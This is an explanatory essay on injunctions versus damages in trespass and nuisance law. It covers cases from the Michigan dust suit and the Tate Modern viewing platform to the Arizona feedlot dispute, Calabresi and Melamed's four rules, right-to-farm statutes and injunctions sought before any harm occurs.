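# Injunction or compensation: remedies for nuisance, trespass and other boundary crossings

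## Trespass, nuisance and the four ways to protect an entitlement

Trespass and nuisance are the civil wrongs through which courts in common-law countries (England and the countries that adopted its judge-made law) protect people's land from what others do to it. Each involves a boundary crossing, in which a person, object, emission or other effect passes from one person's domain into another's without permission. A landowner who proves either wrong can ask for two main remedies: an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and damages, which are money for the harm.

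Suppose a factory's dust falls on the house next door. An injunction would give the neighbour clean air but might close the factory. Damages would let the factory keep running, and the neighbour would receive some money but still have to live with the dust. The court chooses between these remedies only after deciding that the dust is a legal wrong, and what the neighbour must prove depends on which wrong he alleges.

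### What the neighbour has to prove

Trespass to land is a physical entry without permission, and it is wrongful even if it does no damage. Private nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the use or enjoyment of someone's land. Dust is hard to classify because it physically enters the land but does not fit the ordinary idea of a trespass.

In 1999 the Michigan Court of Appeals had to decide whether dust settling on homes was a trespass or a nuisance. The Empire Mine, a very large iron mine, blasted rock about three times a week near the village of Palmer, and a fine, oily dust settled inside and outside the houses. Residents complained of grey or black snow. The dust that fell each month formed a layer thinner than a sheet of paper, but this was four times what settled on the surrounding communities. According to the evidence at trial, the mine had kept within air-quality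 standards. A jury awarded fifty-two residents $599,199 for trespass but could not agree about nuisance. Judge O'Connell (1999), in *Adams v. Cleveland-Cliffs Iron Co*, vacated the award and sent the case back because airborne dust, noise and vibration belong to nuisance.

His reasoning starts from the idea that owning land involves several separate rights, among them a right to keep others out and a right to enjoy the place in peace. Trespass violates the right to exclude. Someone who enters uninvited has already taken what that right protects, namely the owner's say over who comes in, so the owner has nothing further to prove and the court presumes at least nominal damages. A Wisconsin case gives an idea of how small those can be. Justice Bablitch (1997) describes how a company called Steenberg Homes, after Harvey and Lois Jacque had flatly refused permission, ploughed a path through their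 snow-covered field to deliver a mobile home. The Jacques proved no loss, and the jury gave them one dollar in nominal damages. (It added $100,000 to punish the company, which raises separate questions about deliberate trespass.)

Enjoyment is different because neighbours constantly disturb one another by cooking, mowing and raising children. If everyone had a right to be free of every disturbance, nobody could use land. Nuisance law therefore requires the harm to be substantial and the interference unreasonable. In the Michigan test, as O'Connell describes it, the neighbour must prove significant harm, and the court judges reasonableness by assessing the overall value of the defendant's activity as a matter of public policy.

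Washington, Alabama and Oregon are among the other American states that let landowners sue in trespass over airborne particles. If trespass needed no proof of harm, every landowner within a hundred miles of a smokestack would have a claim, so courts in these states require actual and substantial damage, and to some extent weigh that damage against the usefulness of the plant. O'Connell objected that this merely rebuilds nuisance under the name of trespass, and it is hard to see much difference in what a landowner must prove. His own test depends on which right is invaded, however severe the damage. He therefore accepted that vibrations strong enough to shatter every window and bring down the masonry would still fall outside trespass, because they invade the use of the house and not the right to keep people out of it.

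What counts as unreasonable varies by country. In the UK Supreme Court case *Fearn & others v Board of Trustees of the Tate Gallery* (2023), nothing tangible crossed the boundary. The Tate Modern, a public art gallery in London, had opened a viewing platform that drew some 500,000 to 600,000 people a year, many of whom looked, waved or pointed cameras into the glass-walled flats opposite. The judges found a nuisance by three to two. The majority asked whether the interference was substantial by the standards of an ordinary person, and then whether the gallery was merely using its land in a common and ordinary way, given the character of the area. The two dissenting judges preferred a looser test of what is objectively reasonable between neighbours who must each give way a little, and would have expected the flat owners to consider blinds.

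The majority also held that public benefit is no defence to a claim in nuisance. Judges may consider it when they choose the remedy, and it may persuade them to award damages instead of an injunction. A factory's usefulness to the town can therefore defeat a neighbour's claim entirely in Michigan, while in England it can at most replace his injunction with damages. The flat owners had asked for an injunction or, failing that, damages. The judges had heard no argument on which remedy to grant, and returned the question to the High Court.

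Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public holds in common, such as the right to use a highway or a river. If the factory's dust also blinded drivers on the road outside, that would be a public nuisance. Public authorities usually bring these cases, and a private person can sue only over a special injury of their own.

### Enforcing an order and enforcing a debt

The two remedies differ in what happens when the factory ignores them. Disobeying an injunction is contempt of court. Justice Blackmun (1994) set out the main forms of contempt in the US Supreme Court case *Mine Workers v. Bagwell*. In civil contempt, the judge may jail someone until he obeys the order, or fine him for each day he does not. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, repeats the old saying that such a prisoner carries the keys of his prison in his own pocket. A civil fine may also compensate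 the other side for its losses. In criminal contempt, the judge imposes a fixed jail term or fine for past disobedience. Obeying later does not reduce the penalty, and the accused has the protections of a criminal trial.

That case arose from a 1989 coal strike, during which a Virginia judge ordered the mineworkers' union to stop blocking entrances, throwing objects and scattering tire-damaging spikes on the roads. After 72 violations the judge fined the union $642,000 and set future fines of $100,000 for each violent breach and $20,000 for each non-violent one. More than 400 further violations followed, and the fines passed $64 million, of which about $52 million was to go to the state and two counties. The Supreme Court held that this $52 million was criminal punishment, which the judge could not impose without a jury.

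Paying $20,000 per breach did not give the union a legal right to breach the order, even though a schedule like that resembles a price list. The order stayed in force after each payment, and the next blocked entrance was a new contempt. Blackmun compared the union's position with that of any citizen who can avoid a criminal penalty by obeying the law.

A judgment for damages creates a debt. Under *Rule 69. Execution*, one of the US federal rules of civil procedure, a creditor ordinarily enforces the judgment through a writ of execution, which the U.S. Marshals Service describes as a court's direction to a marshal to enforce and satisfy the judgment. In practice that tends to mean seizing and selling the debtor's property. This doesn't stop the dust, so if it keeps falling, the neighbour may have to sue again, unless the court has ordered permanent damages, one payment for all past and future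 harm.

### Who prevails, and with what protection

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) supplied the vocabulary most scholars now use to discuss this choice. It separates two decisions that lawyers had tended to treat as one.

The first-order decision is which of two conflicting parties gets the entitlement and so prevails. One may want to make noise and the other to have silence, or one may want to pollute and the other to breathe clean air. Calabresi and Melamed argue that a state cannot avoid choosing, because if it stands back the stronger party wins. In their example, a small man who owns cabbages can keep them from a bigger man only if the state steps in. The state must also step in if the cabbages are communal and the bigger man will not share them.

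A court that does nothing still favours one side. Calabresi and Melamed point out that when the law leaves a loss where it falls after a car accident, the state has in effect granted the injurer an entitlement to be free of liability, and it will stop the victim's friends from taking compensation by force. Likewise, a judge who refuses the neighbour any remedy has decided in the factory's favour. Calabresi and Melamed group a society's reasons for choosing who gets the entitlement into economic efficiency, the distribution of wealth and a residual category they call other justice reasons.

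The second-order decision is how to protect whoever won. They distinguish three kinds of protection.

Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts, and the holder can refuse to sell. The state decides who holds the entitlement but does not set its value.

Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the entitlement if he is willing to pay a value set by a court or other official body. That value may be an honest estimate of what the holder would have asked for, but the holder cannot change it by objecting that he would have asked for more.

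Under an inalienability rule, the law forbids some or all transfers of the entitlement even between a willing buyer and a willing seller.

Calabresi and Melamed describe property rules as the form of protection that requires the least state intervention. They add in a footnote that this is only because the state does not have to value the entitlement. A right that is hard to enforce, such as personal security in a city, may require more intervention under a property rule than an easily administered liability rule would.

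This classification is separate from the distinction between trespass and nuisance, which concerns what the landowner must prove to win. A landowner who wins in nuisance has property-rule protection if the court enjoins the defendant, but liability-rule protection if the court awards only damages.

### The four pollution rules

Writers on pollution had recognised three outcomes. The neighbour could get an injunction against the pollution, collect damages while it continued, or get nothing and have to pay the polluter to stop. Calabresi and Melamed then asked separately who holds the entitlement and how the law protects it. Two answers to each question gave four combinations, one of which the earlier writers had missed.

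| Rule | Who holds the entitlement | Who can settle the matter without the other's consent | Who sets the price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One: injunction | Neighbour (property rule) | Neighbour, by having the dust stopped | Neighbour, for allowing the dust |
| Two: damages only | Neighbour (liability rule) | Factory, by paying and carrying on | Court |
| Three: no nuisance | Factory (property rule) | Factory, by carrying on | Factory, for stopping the dust |
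| Four: compensated injunction | Factory (liability rule) | Neighbour, by paying for the dust to stop | Court or other official body |

Under rules one and three, the person who holds the entitlement also controls what happens. Under rules two and four, the other side has control, and the holder has only a right to be paid.

Suppose the neighbour would accept the dust for at least $30,000 and would pay up to the same sum to be rid of it, while stopping it would cost the factory $50,000. The court slightly underestimates both figures, putting the neighbour's harm at $20,000 and the factory's cost at $45,000. Under rule one, the factory must buy the neighbour's permission, and any price between $30,000 and $50,000 leaves both better off than stopping the dust. Under rule two, the factory pays $20,000 and carries on, leaving the neighbour $10,000 short by his own reckoning. Under rule three,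 the factory carries on and pays nothing, because the neighbour would offer at most $30,000 and stopping would cost it $50,000. Under rule four, the neighbour may stop the dust by paying $45,000, but he doesn't because clean air is worth only $30,000 to him.

If the two sides reach a bargain under rule one, then with these figures the dust keeps falling under all four rules and only the payments differ. With worse estimates or a failed bargain, the amount of dust would also differ between rules, and the efficiency arguments for one rule over another start from those differences.

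Calabresi and Melamed started from Frank Michelman's account, which covered three rules but missed the fourth. They explain that even a scholar as able as Michelman missed it because legal scholars learn nuisance law by reading cases. The fourth rule hardly appeared in cases, since courts are badly placed to apply it.

Compensation under rule four is hard to collect. Suppose that a thousand households would gain if the factory stopped. If contributions are voluntary, each household has a reason to let the others pay. If the court instead makes everyone who benefits contribute, it has to work out who gained and by how much, and then impose what amounts to a tax. Rule two can also involve a thousand households, but each victim can choose whether to come forward and prove his own injury. Under rule four, the court must charge an unwilling household for a benefit, when the household may sincerely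 say that it never minded the dust. Calabresi and Melamed note that in other parts of the law, courts are similarly reluctant to charge people for benefits they never asked for.

Legislatures and local authorities can tax, so they can apply the fourth rule where a court would find it awkward. Calabresi and Melamed suggest that this rule may be the most frequently used device once one looks outside the courts. One of their examples is a town that requires a developer to give up part of his land for a park or a school, and compensates him by letting him build more densely on the rest. Their claim about frequency is plausible, but they support it with examples rather than a count.

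A court applied something very like rule four at almost the same time. Kennedy and Fisher (2006), in *Introduction to Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed*, recount that the Arizona Supreme Court ordered a cattle feedlot to close because its smells and flies troubled a new retirement community, but made the community's developer pay a reasonable part of the cost of moving or closing it. The judges seem not to have known of the article, which had not yet been published. It probably helped that a single developer sought the order, so nobody had to divide the cost among the residents.

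Kennedy and Fisher expand the four rules into a table of six by adding an inalienable entitlement on each side: a neighbour who may not sell his freedom from dust at any price, and a factory that may not sell its right to pollute. Calabresi and Melamed thought the factory's inalienable right might seem fanciful, but a state could conceivably want it if it believed that keeping production going would benefit everyone in the long run. On the neighbour's side, they considered a general ban on pollution unrealistic and saw more use for inalienability in capping the level of pollution.

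### One house under three kinds of protection

Calabresi and Melamed insist that most entitlements are mixed, meaning that different rules protect the same thing in different situations. Their example is a house. If a private buyer wants it, a property rule applies, and the owner can refuse any offer. If the government wants the land for a road, it can use eminent domain, its power to take private property for compensation, and the owner has only the protection of a liability rule. If the owner is drunk or mentally incompetent, an inalienability rule applies, and he cannot make a valid sale even at a good price.

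Kidneys are also protected in more than one way. A society may forbid their sale and still award damages to a person who loses one in a car accident. So it is useful to ask what protects any given entitlement against a particular person in particular circumstances.

A property rule gives the neighbour a veto that he can give up, so an injunction against a factory's dust is not an absolute prohibition, even though it is worded like one. The factory can pay him not to seek the order, or it can buy his land and resell it to somebody who agrees to live with the dust. Only an inalienability rule would prevent such a deal. That kind of rule can make sense when the deal would hurt people who are not party to it, such as other households downwind or, in a case that Calabresi and Melamed raise, later generations who would inherit damage they could not reverse.

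The trial judge dissolved the Virginia strike injunction after the union and the coal companies settled their dispute and jointly asked for the case to be dismissed. The judge also cancelled the roughly $12 million in fines due to the companies, but refused to cancel the other $52 million, which the judge considered owed to the public.

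## Deciding how much it matters who was there first

Suppose the factory had been blowing dust for thirty years before the neighbour bought his house. He could see the chimney when he signed the contract, so the factory's owner will say he has only himself to blame. Lawyers call this objection "coming to the nuisance". English judges mostly reject it. Arizona's highest court once used it as a reason to make a newcomer pay for the injunction he wanted, and American legislatures have made a similar objection a complete defence for farms.

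### A doctor, a blacksmith and a cricket club

In *Sturges v Bridgman* (1879), a London confectioner had pounded his ingredients in large mortars at the back of his house for more than twenty years. The noise and vibration caused no trouble until the doctor who owned the house behind built a consulting room at the end of his garden, against the wall of the confectioner's kitchen, and found them too disruptive to work there. The doctor won an injunction, and the Court of Appeal upheld it.

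The confectioner relied on prescription, the rule that someone who openly does something to a neighbour's land for twenty years can acquire a right to continue. The judges held that the twenty years begin only when the neighbour could have sued. The pounding was not a nuisance to anyone until the doctor built his consulting room, so he had no way to stop it before then, and nobody could treat his silence as consent.

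Lord Justice Thesiger gave the example of a blacksmith who sets up his forge on an empty moor. If years of hammering gave the smith a permanent right to make noise, he could prevent the owner of the surrounding moor from ever building houses on it, simply because he had started first. The smith would have paid the owner nothing, and the owner would never have had a chance to object.

Collins reports in *Indemnification Of A Nuisance Defendant* that most American courts take a similar view, for similar reasons. If being first were a complete defence, one person could subject a large area to his smoke or smell for ever and push down the price of the land around him. These courts consider who came first only as one factor in deciding whether the defendant's land use is reasonable. A minority of courts reject the late arrival's claim altogether.

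A newcomer who buys land near a nuisance makes a windfall mainly when the law is uncertain, because he may pay a price that assumes he will lose in court and then win. Where everyone knows that a buyer can sue, the seller can charge for that right, so the buyer pays close to the full price of land with clean air. This weakens the minority's argument that the newcomer bought cheaply because of the nuisance and will make a windfall if a judge removes it.

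*Miller v Jackson* (1977) applied the English rule to more sympathetic defendants. A village club in County Durham had played cricket on its ground since about 1905. A developer built houses along the edge, the Millers bought one in 1972, and balls kept landing on their property. In the Court of Appeal, two of the three judges followed *Sturges* and found a nuisance, while Lord Denning found none. But one of the two joined him in refusing an injunction, partly because the Millers had chosen a house beside a cricket ground. The club could therefore keep playing, and the Millers received £400 for past and future trouble.

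So the club was liable despite being there first, but being first helped it to keep playing. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Coventry v Lawrence* (2014) that a claimant's late arrival is not in itself a defence.

### Sun City grows towards the feedlot

This approach was harder to apply to the dispute between the Arizona feedlot and the retirement community, because the newcomer was a large company that had built a new town. The chronology below comes from the Arizona Supreme Court's *Spur Industries, Inc. v. Del E. Webb Development Co* (1972). Olive Avenue, which runs east and west, separated the two sides.

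| Date | The feedlot | The town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1954–56 | Two businesses open cattle pens half a mile south of Olive Avenue in 1956 | Youngtown, a small retirement community, begins in 1954, a mile and a half north of the avenue |
| Spring 1959 | 7,500 to 8,500 cattle on 35 acres | Del Webb's company starts planning Sun City on 20,000 acres of farmland |
| September 1959 | The owners level ground for more pens | Webb has started on a golf course |
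| 1960 | Spur buys the pens and begins expanding north and south | Webb offers the first homes in January; by May, 450 to 500 are finished or under way |
| 1962 | Spur completes the expansion, at 114 acres | Building continues southward |
| December 1967 | 20,000 to 30,000 cattle, within 500 feet of the avenue | Webb's property reaches the avenue |

The first finished house stood about two and a half miles from the pens, and in 1960 Webb did not regard the smell as a problem. The company kept building towards the pens. Thomas Breen, who ran its housing division, dated the serious trouble from 1963. When asked whether the company had planned to build as far as possible until buyers' resistance stopped it, he agreed that this was a reasonable description.

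Webb sued in 1967, complaining that more than 1,300 lots were unfit to sell for houses. Spur's 30,000 cattle each produced 35 to 40 pounds of wet manure a day, over a million pounds in total, and the prevailing wind blew from the pens towards the houses. The judges accepted that Spur managed the feedlot well, but there were still flies, and some residents could not enjoy the outdoor life that Webb had advertised.

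The town as a whole grew despite the smell, and Webb's loss was in the lots nearest the pens. Meeker (2025), who took charge of Webb's retirement communities in 1965, reports in *Overview* that annual sales rose from 395 homes that year to 1,175 in 1968.

### Why Spur had to leave and Webb had to pay

Justice Cameron, writing for a unanimous court, said the judges would have felt justified in refusing Webb any relief if it had been the only one hurt, because it had come to the nuisance. They ordered Spur to close for the sake of the people living in Sun City, who were not parties to the case. Webb could raise their interest because its lost sales counted as the special injury that a private claim in public nuisance requires.

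The residents had also moved towards the smell. Collins points out that the distinction is odd, because if coming to the nuisance bars an individual, each resident who sued for his own losses ought to fail, even though the residents had just succeeded together as "the public". One defence of the result is that a single business should not be able to impose its smell on a whole town just by getting there early. A public-health statute also made a breeding place for flies in a populous area a public nuisance, and Collins thinks it left the judges little choice about the injunction.

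Webb won its order "not because Webb is blameless", in Cameron's words. It had taken advantage of cheap rural land, sold in tracts large enough for a town, and had brought people to the feedlot when it could foresee the result. Nothing had suggested, when the pens opened, that a city would appear beside them. The court therefore made Webb indemnify Spur for its loss. Webb had paid $750 an acre when land around Phoenix cost about $2,000, a difference of about $25 million on 20,000 acres, which makes the burden look bearable. Most of that difference presumably reflected the distance from Phoenix rather than the cattle.

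How much Webb owed was less clear. In one paragraph Cameron ordered it to pay "a reasonable amount of the cost of moving or shutting down". In the next he sent the case back for a hearing on the damages Spur had sustained as a reasonable and direct result of the injunction. Suppose moving the cattle cost $1 million and the interruption cost Spur another $500,000 in lost profit. Webb might then owe a fair share of the $1 million, all of it, or $1.5 million.

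The answer depends partly on why Webb had to pay at all, and Collins complains that the court never gave an adequate basis. He tries three:

- If Webb had been unjustly enriched, its gain from the newly saleable lots might cap the payment.
- If Webb was the active wrongdoer and Spur a passive one, Spur would have to be free of personal fault.
- If Webb had left Spur to perform a duty that was really Webb's own, the ordinary law of indemnity would shift the entire loss, with no sharing according to blame.

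Collins believes that the court had the last of these in mind, and if so Webb owed everything.

Meeker says that Webb paid $1,224,000 for Spur's move, preferring this to spending an estimated $1.5 to $2 million on taking the case to the US Supreme Court. He was recalling events from the losing side of that argument, and he wrongly remembers that the Arizona judges reversed the injunction, but a company executive would know a figure like the payment. Spur had refused roughly the same deal before the five years of litigation, when Webb offered to buy the land and pay for the move.

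### The residents' own claims

Sun City residents had been suing Spur separately since 1967 for the harm to their homes. After the court made Webb pay for the move, Spur asked to bring Webb into these cases so that Webb would have to reimburse any damages Spur owed the residents. The trial judge dismissed the request. In February 1973 the Arizona Supreme Court reversed the dismissal by four votes to one.

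The ruling was narrower than it sounded, because the majority decided only that the 1972 judgment had not already settled the matter. A court would still have to decide, for each of more than 400 plaintiffs, whether that plaintiff had suffered damage and whether Webb's conduct towards them meant it should reimburse Spur. *Court picks defendants* (1973), an editorial in the local paper, the News-Sun, said that Webb would have to pay part of the damages if the residents won. It put the number of residents suing at 145, and objected that people who have been harmed should choose for themselves whom to sue.

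Holohan (1973) was the lone dissenter in *Spur Feeding Co. v. Superior Court of Maricopa Cty*. He thought his colleagues were wrong to treat Spur as an innocent party, since running a public nuisance was a crime in Arizona, Webb had a right to build on its own land, and Spur had no right to spread its smell over that land. Each year that Spur enlarged its operation, it "magnified its wrong". He warned that if courts followed these decisions, anyone who sent smoke or stench over his neighbours might be guaranteed against loss whenever one of them tried to stop him.

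### Did Spur's own growth weaken its claim?

Cameron's statement that nobody could have foreseen a city is convincing for 1956, but much less so for the years when most of the feedlot was built. Spur bought the pens in 1960, when hundreds of houses were already going up, and then more than tripled the acreage. Youngtown, a retirement community about two miles from the site, had already existed for two years when the first pens opened. Local press reports kept with the News-Sun editorial mention Youngtown residents among the plaintiffs, and some of them may have moved there before the feedlot opened.

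According to the same press reports, Webb's lawyer argued in closing at the 1970 trial that his client could not have foreseen Spur's expansion from 35 acres to more than 110. Spur's lawyer replied that Spur had grown by about 300 per cent and Sun City by several thousand per cent. This reply slightly misses the point, since Sun City's growth didn't make the pens smell any worse.

A better argument for Spur is that even its original 35 acres would very likely have been a nuisance once there were houses on Olive Avenue, and the feedlot would still have had to move. Those acres held around 8,000 cattle, which at the court's own figures would produce about 300,000 pounds of wet manure a day. Collins also treats people's arrival as the immediate cause of the conflict, but admits that the expansion makes Spur look less passive.

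The fairest result was probably for Webb to pay to move the part of the feedlot that existed before Sun City and for Spur to pay to move the rest. If the cost of moving were proportional to acreage, Webb's share of the $1,224,000 would have been about $376,000. The real share could differ a good deal, because some moving costs don't depend on size, but the estimate gives an idea of how much money depended on a distinction the court didn't address.

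Spur's behaviour after the suit began is also in dispute. Meeker says that Spur piled more than 58,000 tons of manure along Olive Avenue and moved it only when the county health department ordered it removed. Spur announced in 1970 that it had spent $4,000 on pipes that released an odour-neutralising vapour whenever the wind blew towards the houses. Both accounts come from interested parties. If Meeker's account is right, it is hard to reconcile with the ruling that Spur had to leave through no wrongdoing of its own.

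### What if there is no developer to charge?

Cameron limited the remedy to a developer who foreseeably brings a population into a farming or industrial area. He added that Spur would have had to bear the cost itself in the ordinary case, if it had opened near the outskirts of a city and the city had grown out to meet it.

That leaves a large gap, because most suburbs grow through the decisions of many builders and thousands of buyers, none of whom alone brings the population. The feedlot suffers the same loss either way, but recovers compensation only if its new neighbours arrived through one company. Even a single developer may have sold its last lot and closed by the time the case ends. As Collins notes, there would then be no further benefit to recover on the unjust-enrichment theory.

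A developer who understood the 1972 decision might also stay out of court and let its customers sue. They would get the injunction without anyone asking the developer for money. The 1973 ruling partly prevents this, since the feedlot can bring the developer into the case. But if the question has to be argued separately for each of 400 households, the cost may exceed what is at stake for most of them. A local authority could more simply charge a fee on every new house near an existing feedlot and put the money towards moving the feedlot. It would have to charge the fee while the houses were being built, before anyone knew how bad the conflict would be.

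### Right-to-farm statutes

American legislatures went further than the Arizona judges. Every state has a right-to-farm statute, and most passed their first one in the late 1970s or the 1980s. Under a typical early version, changes in the neighbourhood cannot make a farm a nuisance if it has operated for some period, often a year, and was not a nuisance when it began. The farmer usually loses this protection if he runs the farm negligently or breaks the law. Where the statute applies, the neighbour gets neither an injunction nor damages. This is rule three, under which anyone who wants the smell to stop must pay the farmer to stop it.

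So far this resembles the minority rule on coming to the nuisance, and it suits a farmer surrounded by a new suburb. But much of the litigation has involved neighbours who were there first.

In North Carolina, about 500 people sued Murphy-Brown, a subsidiary of the pork producer Smithfield Foods, over smell, flies and night-time trucks at the farms that raised its hogs. The farms kept the waste in open lagoons and sprayed it on fields. In 2017 the federal trial judge refused to apply the state's right-to-farm statute, because it protected farms against changes in the conditions around them, and here the change was the farms themselves. Juries found for the neighbours in all five trials that followed in 2018 and 2019. The largest verdict, $473.5 million for six people, fell to about $94 million under the state's cap on punitive damages. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld liability in the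 first case but ordered a new hearing on the amount of punitive damages. Smithfield then settled.

The legislature had already changed the law for later cases. In 2017 it limited compensation to the lost market or rental value of the neighbour's property, which excludes payment for years of discomfort. In 2018 it removed the requirement of changed conditions. A neighbour must now own or lawfully occupy land within half a mile, and must sue within a year of the farm's opening or of a fundamental change in it. Growth in size does not count as a fundamental change. The legislature overrode the governor's vetoes of both bills, and a state appeals court upheld the amendments in 2021.

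Under the amended statute it hardly matters who came first. A family that has lived in its house for three generations has one year to sue a hog farm that opens next door, and after that the farm may grow. Thesiger's objection is stronger here than in the blacksmith's case, because the farm acquires a right over land where people already live.

Indiana's courts reached a similar result without such an amendment. In *Himsel v. Himsel* (2019), two couples had lived in their homes for years before a relative of one of them put up barns for 8,000 hogs on land that had grown crops for decades. The Indiana Court of Appeals treated the couples as having moved into a farming area, and the statute barred their claim. Priority depended on how broadly the court described the activity, because the couples had arrived after farming began but well before the hogs.

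### Does immunity take the neighbours' property?

If a legislature gives a farm the right to send its smell across the boundary, it may have taken property from the neighbour, and the US and state constitutions require compensation for that. The Iowa Supreme Court accepted this argument in *Bormann v. Board of Supervisors* (1998). A county had designated land as an agricultural area, which gave farms on it immunity from nuisance suits. The judges reasoned that the right to maintain a nuisance over someone else's land is an easement, a limited property right in land that another person owns. The immunity was void because the state had given the farms this easement without compensating the neighbours.

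The argument is strong on its own terms, because the farm could have bought exactly the same right from the neighbour by contract, and nobody would have doubted that this was a transfer of property. But the argument is hard to limit. Legislatures often adjust the law of nuisance, and if every reduction in a neighbour's right to sue required payment, many ordinary land-use laws would require it too. Courts in Idaho and Indiana declined to follow *Bormann*.

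In 2004 the Iowa Supreme Court used both the takings argument and the state constitution's clause on inalienable rights to limit another immunity, this one for large livestock operations. It retreated in *Garrison v. New Fashion Pork* (2022), where a landowner who had been in place for decades sued over a nearby hog operation and lost by four votes to three. The court overruled the test it had built on the inalienable-rights clause and asked only whether the legislature had a rational basis for the immunity. It is uncertain how much of *Bormann* would survive a new challenge.

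As of 2026, how much it matters who was there first in an American farm case depends mostly on the state. Some statutes still protect a farm only if the neighbourhood grew up around it, while others protect almost any farm that has operated for a year or so.

There is also some doubt about whom the statutes help. Loka Ashwood, Danielle Diamond and Fiona Walker (2019), in *Property Rights and Rural Justice*, argue that legislators promoted these laws as a defence of family farmers, but that the laws have mainly benefited big industrial operations, often at the expense of other rural people. The hog cases fit that description. But court records are an imperfect guide, because they don't include small farmers whom nobody sued because of the statute.

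### How the rule affects who builds, and when

Economists assess priority rules by what they encourage people to do before the conflict begins. Suppose a builder could put houses next to an existing feedlot, on a site worth $10,000 more to him than the next best one. The smell would cost the residents $30,000, and moving the feedlot would cost $50,000. The houses should go elsewhere, because building there gains $10,000 and loses at least $30,000.

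If the residents can collect full damages, buyers will pay as much for these houses as for any others. The builder will then build near the feedlot to make an extra $10,000, even though the feedlot's owner will have to pay $30,000 in damages. If the law protects the feedlot, buyers will pay $30,000 less and the builder will choose the other site. With these figures, an indemnity like the one in Arizona also leads him to choose the other site, because building near the feedlot would mean either accepting the lower prices or paying $50,000 to have the feedlot moved.

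Donald Wittman (1980) argues in *First Come, First Served* that a court may encourage people to create conflicts if it looks only for the cheapest solution once both sides are in place. It should consider the whole sequence of events, including whether the later arrival should have come at all. By the time the case reaches court, moving the first user may be the best solution available, but it may still be right to charge the newcomer for the move.

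But protecting the first user also makes it valuable to be first. Suppose a piece of land will suit houses in ten years, and a feedlot there would earn its owner $5,000 less than one further out. If opening first gives him a permanent right, and a builder will later pay $40,000 to be rid of the smell, he does best to put the feedlot where it will most obstruct the housing. Even an honest farmer has some reason to build earlier and bigger than he otherwise would.

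Rohan Pitchford and Christopher Snyder (2003), in *Coming to the Nuisance*, trace this overinvestment to the timing of bargaining. The first user has to invest before anyone knows who the second will be, so the two cannot agree in advance on how much the first should build. By the time they meet, the money is spent, and a first user who holds the right can use a larger investment to demand a larger payment. Bargaining may then settle the dispute sensibly, but it cannot undo the wasteful investment.

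*Sturges* avoids the race, because the blacksmith gains nothing by hammering early. If he wants a lasting right, he can buy one from the owner of the moor, and it should be cheap while the moor is empty. But the moor's owner may later build without counting the smith's loss. Paying the first user only for what he had built before he could foresee the newcomer would reduce both problems. The smith would have no reason to expand in the path of a growing town, and the town's builders would have to count the cost of displacing him. But a judge would have to decide when the newcomer became foreseeable, and that can be arguable. In the Arizona case, the date could be set at Youngtown's founding in 1954, Webb's purchase in 1959 or the first houses in 1960.

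A developer can also avoid the dispute by buying the conflicting property before it builds. Meeker records that when Webb's company assembled land in the 1970s for its next retirement community, Sun City West, it decided to buy the Wetzler property, which contained a cattle feedlot called Lizard Acres.

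## Deciding whether to stop a risky activity before it does harm

Sometimes a landowner hears of a danger early enough to ask a judge to stop it before any harm occurs. American lawyers call this claim anticipatory nuisance, and English lawyers call the order a *quia timet* injunction, from the Latin for "because he fears". The mine, the feedlot and the cricket club, by contrast, were all troubling their neighbours before anyone went to court.

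Suing early has an advantage, because a plan is usually cheaper to change than a finished building. But the judge must rely on predictions, and may stop a harmless activity if they are wrong.

### How likely and how near the harm must be

English judges began with a strict test. In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), a paper maker needed clean river water, and upstream a chemical firm was piling up waste that would start to leak a foul liquid in a few years. The judge required proof of imminent danger and very substantial damage. He refused the injunction because the firm might keep the liquid out of the river, or somebody might discover how to make it harmless. If neither happened, the paper maker could sue again.

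Later judges were more flexible about timing. In *Hooper v Rogers* (1974), a man had cut a track into a slope beside a farmhouse, and erosion threatened to undermine the house eventually. The Court of Appeal held that "imminent" means only that the claim is not premature, and that the required probability of harm varies from case to case. It awarded £750 instead of ordering the man to restore the slope.

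*Not in My Neighborhood* (Teel 2007), a law-review note on large animal farms in Iowa, describes three tests that American courts use to decide whether to stop a project before it does harm. Suppose a company plans a barn for 8,000 hogs near someone's home. Under the strictest test, which a Tennessee court has applied, the neighbour must show that the barn would be a nuisance *per se*, meaning an activity that is a nuisance wherever and however it is done. He would lose, because hog farming is not a nuisance in the right place. Iowa judges will also stop a project that will necessarily become a nuisance in the place chosen for it. The neighbour would have his best chance in Oklahoma, where judges weigh how serious the possible harm is against how useful the project is. They used this test in 1991 to stop a landfill that might have polluted groundwater.

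Under the Iowa test, a judge may consider where a project will be, but not whether its owner will run it badly. A stockyard in a residential district may fail the test because of its location. Iowa judges refused to stop a school, since any nuisance would have depended on how its managers ran it. This distinction is hard to apply to hog farms, because their smell depends on both location and management. Farmers can reduce the smell by planting rows of trees or injecting the manure into the soil. In the Illinois case *Nickels v. Burnett* (2003), the neighbours overcame this difficulty with expert evidence that a barn for 8,000 hogs would inevitably smell very bad at that site, and the court stopped the project.

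The timing of a suit can also determine the remedy. Once a large farm is operating, Teel explains, Iowa judges are reluctant to close it and tend to award damages instead, $45,000 in one case. Before the farm exists, they cannot award damages, so they must either stop the project or let it go ahead. Teel sees this as an advantage for the neighbours. It could also hurt them, because a judge who would have ordered a modest payment may dismiss the claim rather than ban the farm.

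### A chemical landfill above a coal mine

In 1977 SCA Services began burying hazardous chemical waste on 130 acres, mostly inside the Illinois village of Wilsonville. The site lay above an abandoned coal mine, and the village had 73 wells. The state's environmental agency had issued a permit, but Quimbee's *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services, Inc*, a summary of the case, notes that the agency had relied entirely on SCA's own data for the prediction that the ground would sink very little.

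The village sued that April. Its witnesses feared that the mine would collapse and break open the site, that chemicals would reach the groundwater, and that some of the wastes would explode. Other witnesses thought the site was safe or that engineers could repair any subsidence. The trial judge ordered SCA to close the site, dig up the waste and the contaminated soil, and restore the land.

An appeals court upheld the order in 1979. It accepted that the harm was uncertain and possibly distant, but thought it would probably be catastrophic if it happened. The court relied on the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, under which judges should consider the seriousness and the imminence of a threat together. In *The Village of Wilsonville et al. v. SCA Services, Inc* (1981), the Supreme Court of Illinois unanimously upheld the order on a narrower ground. It found it "highly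 probable" that the site would cause substantial injury, and held that a court did not have to wait for the injury to happen.

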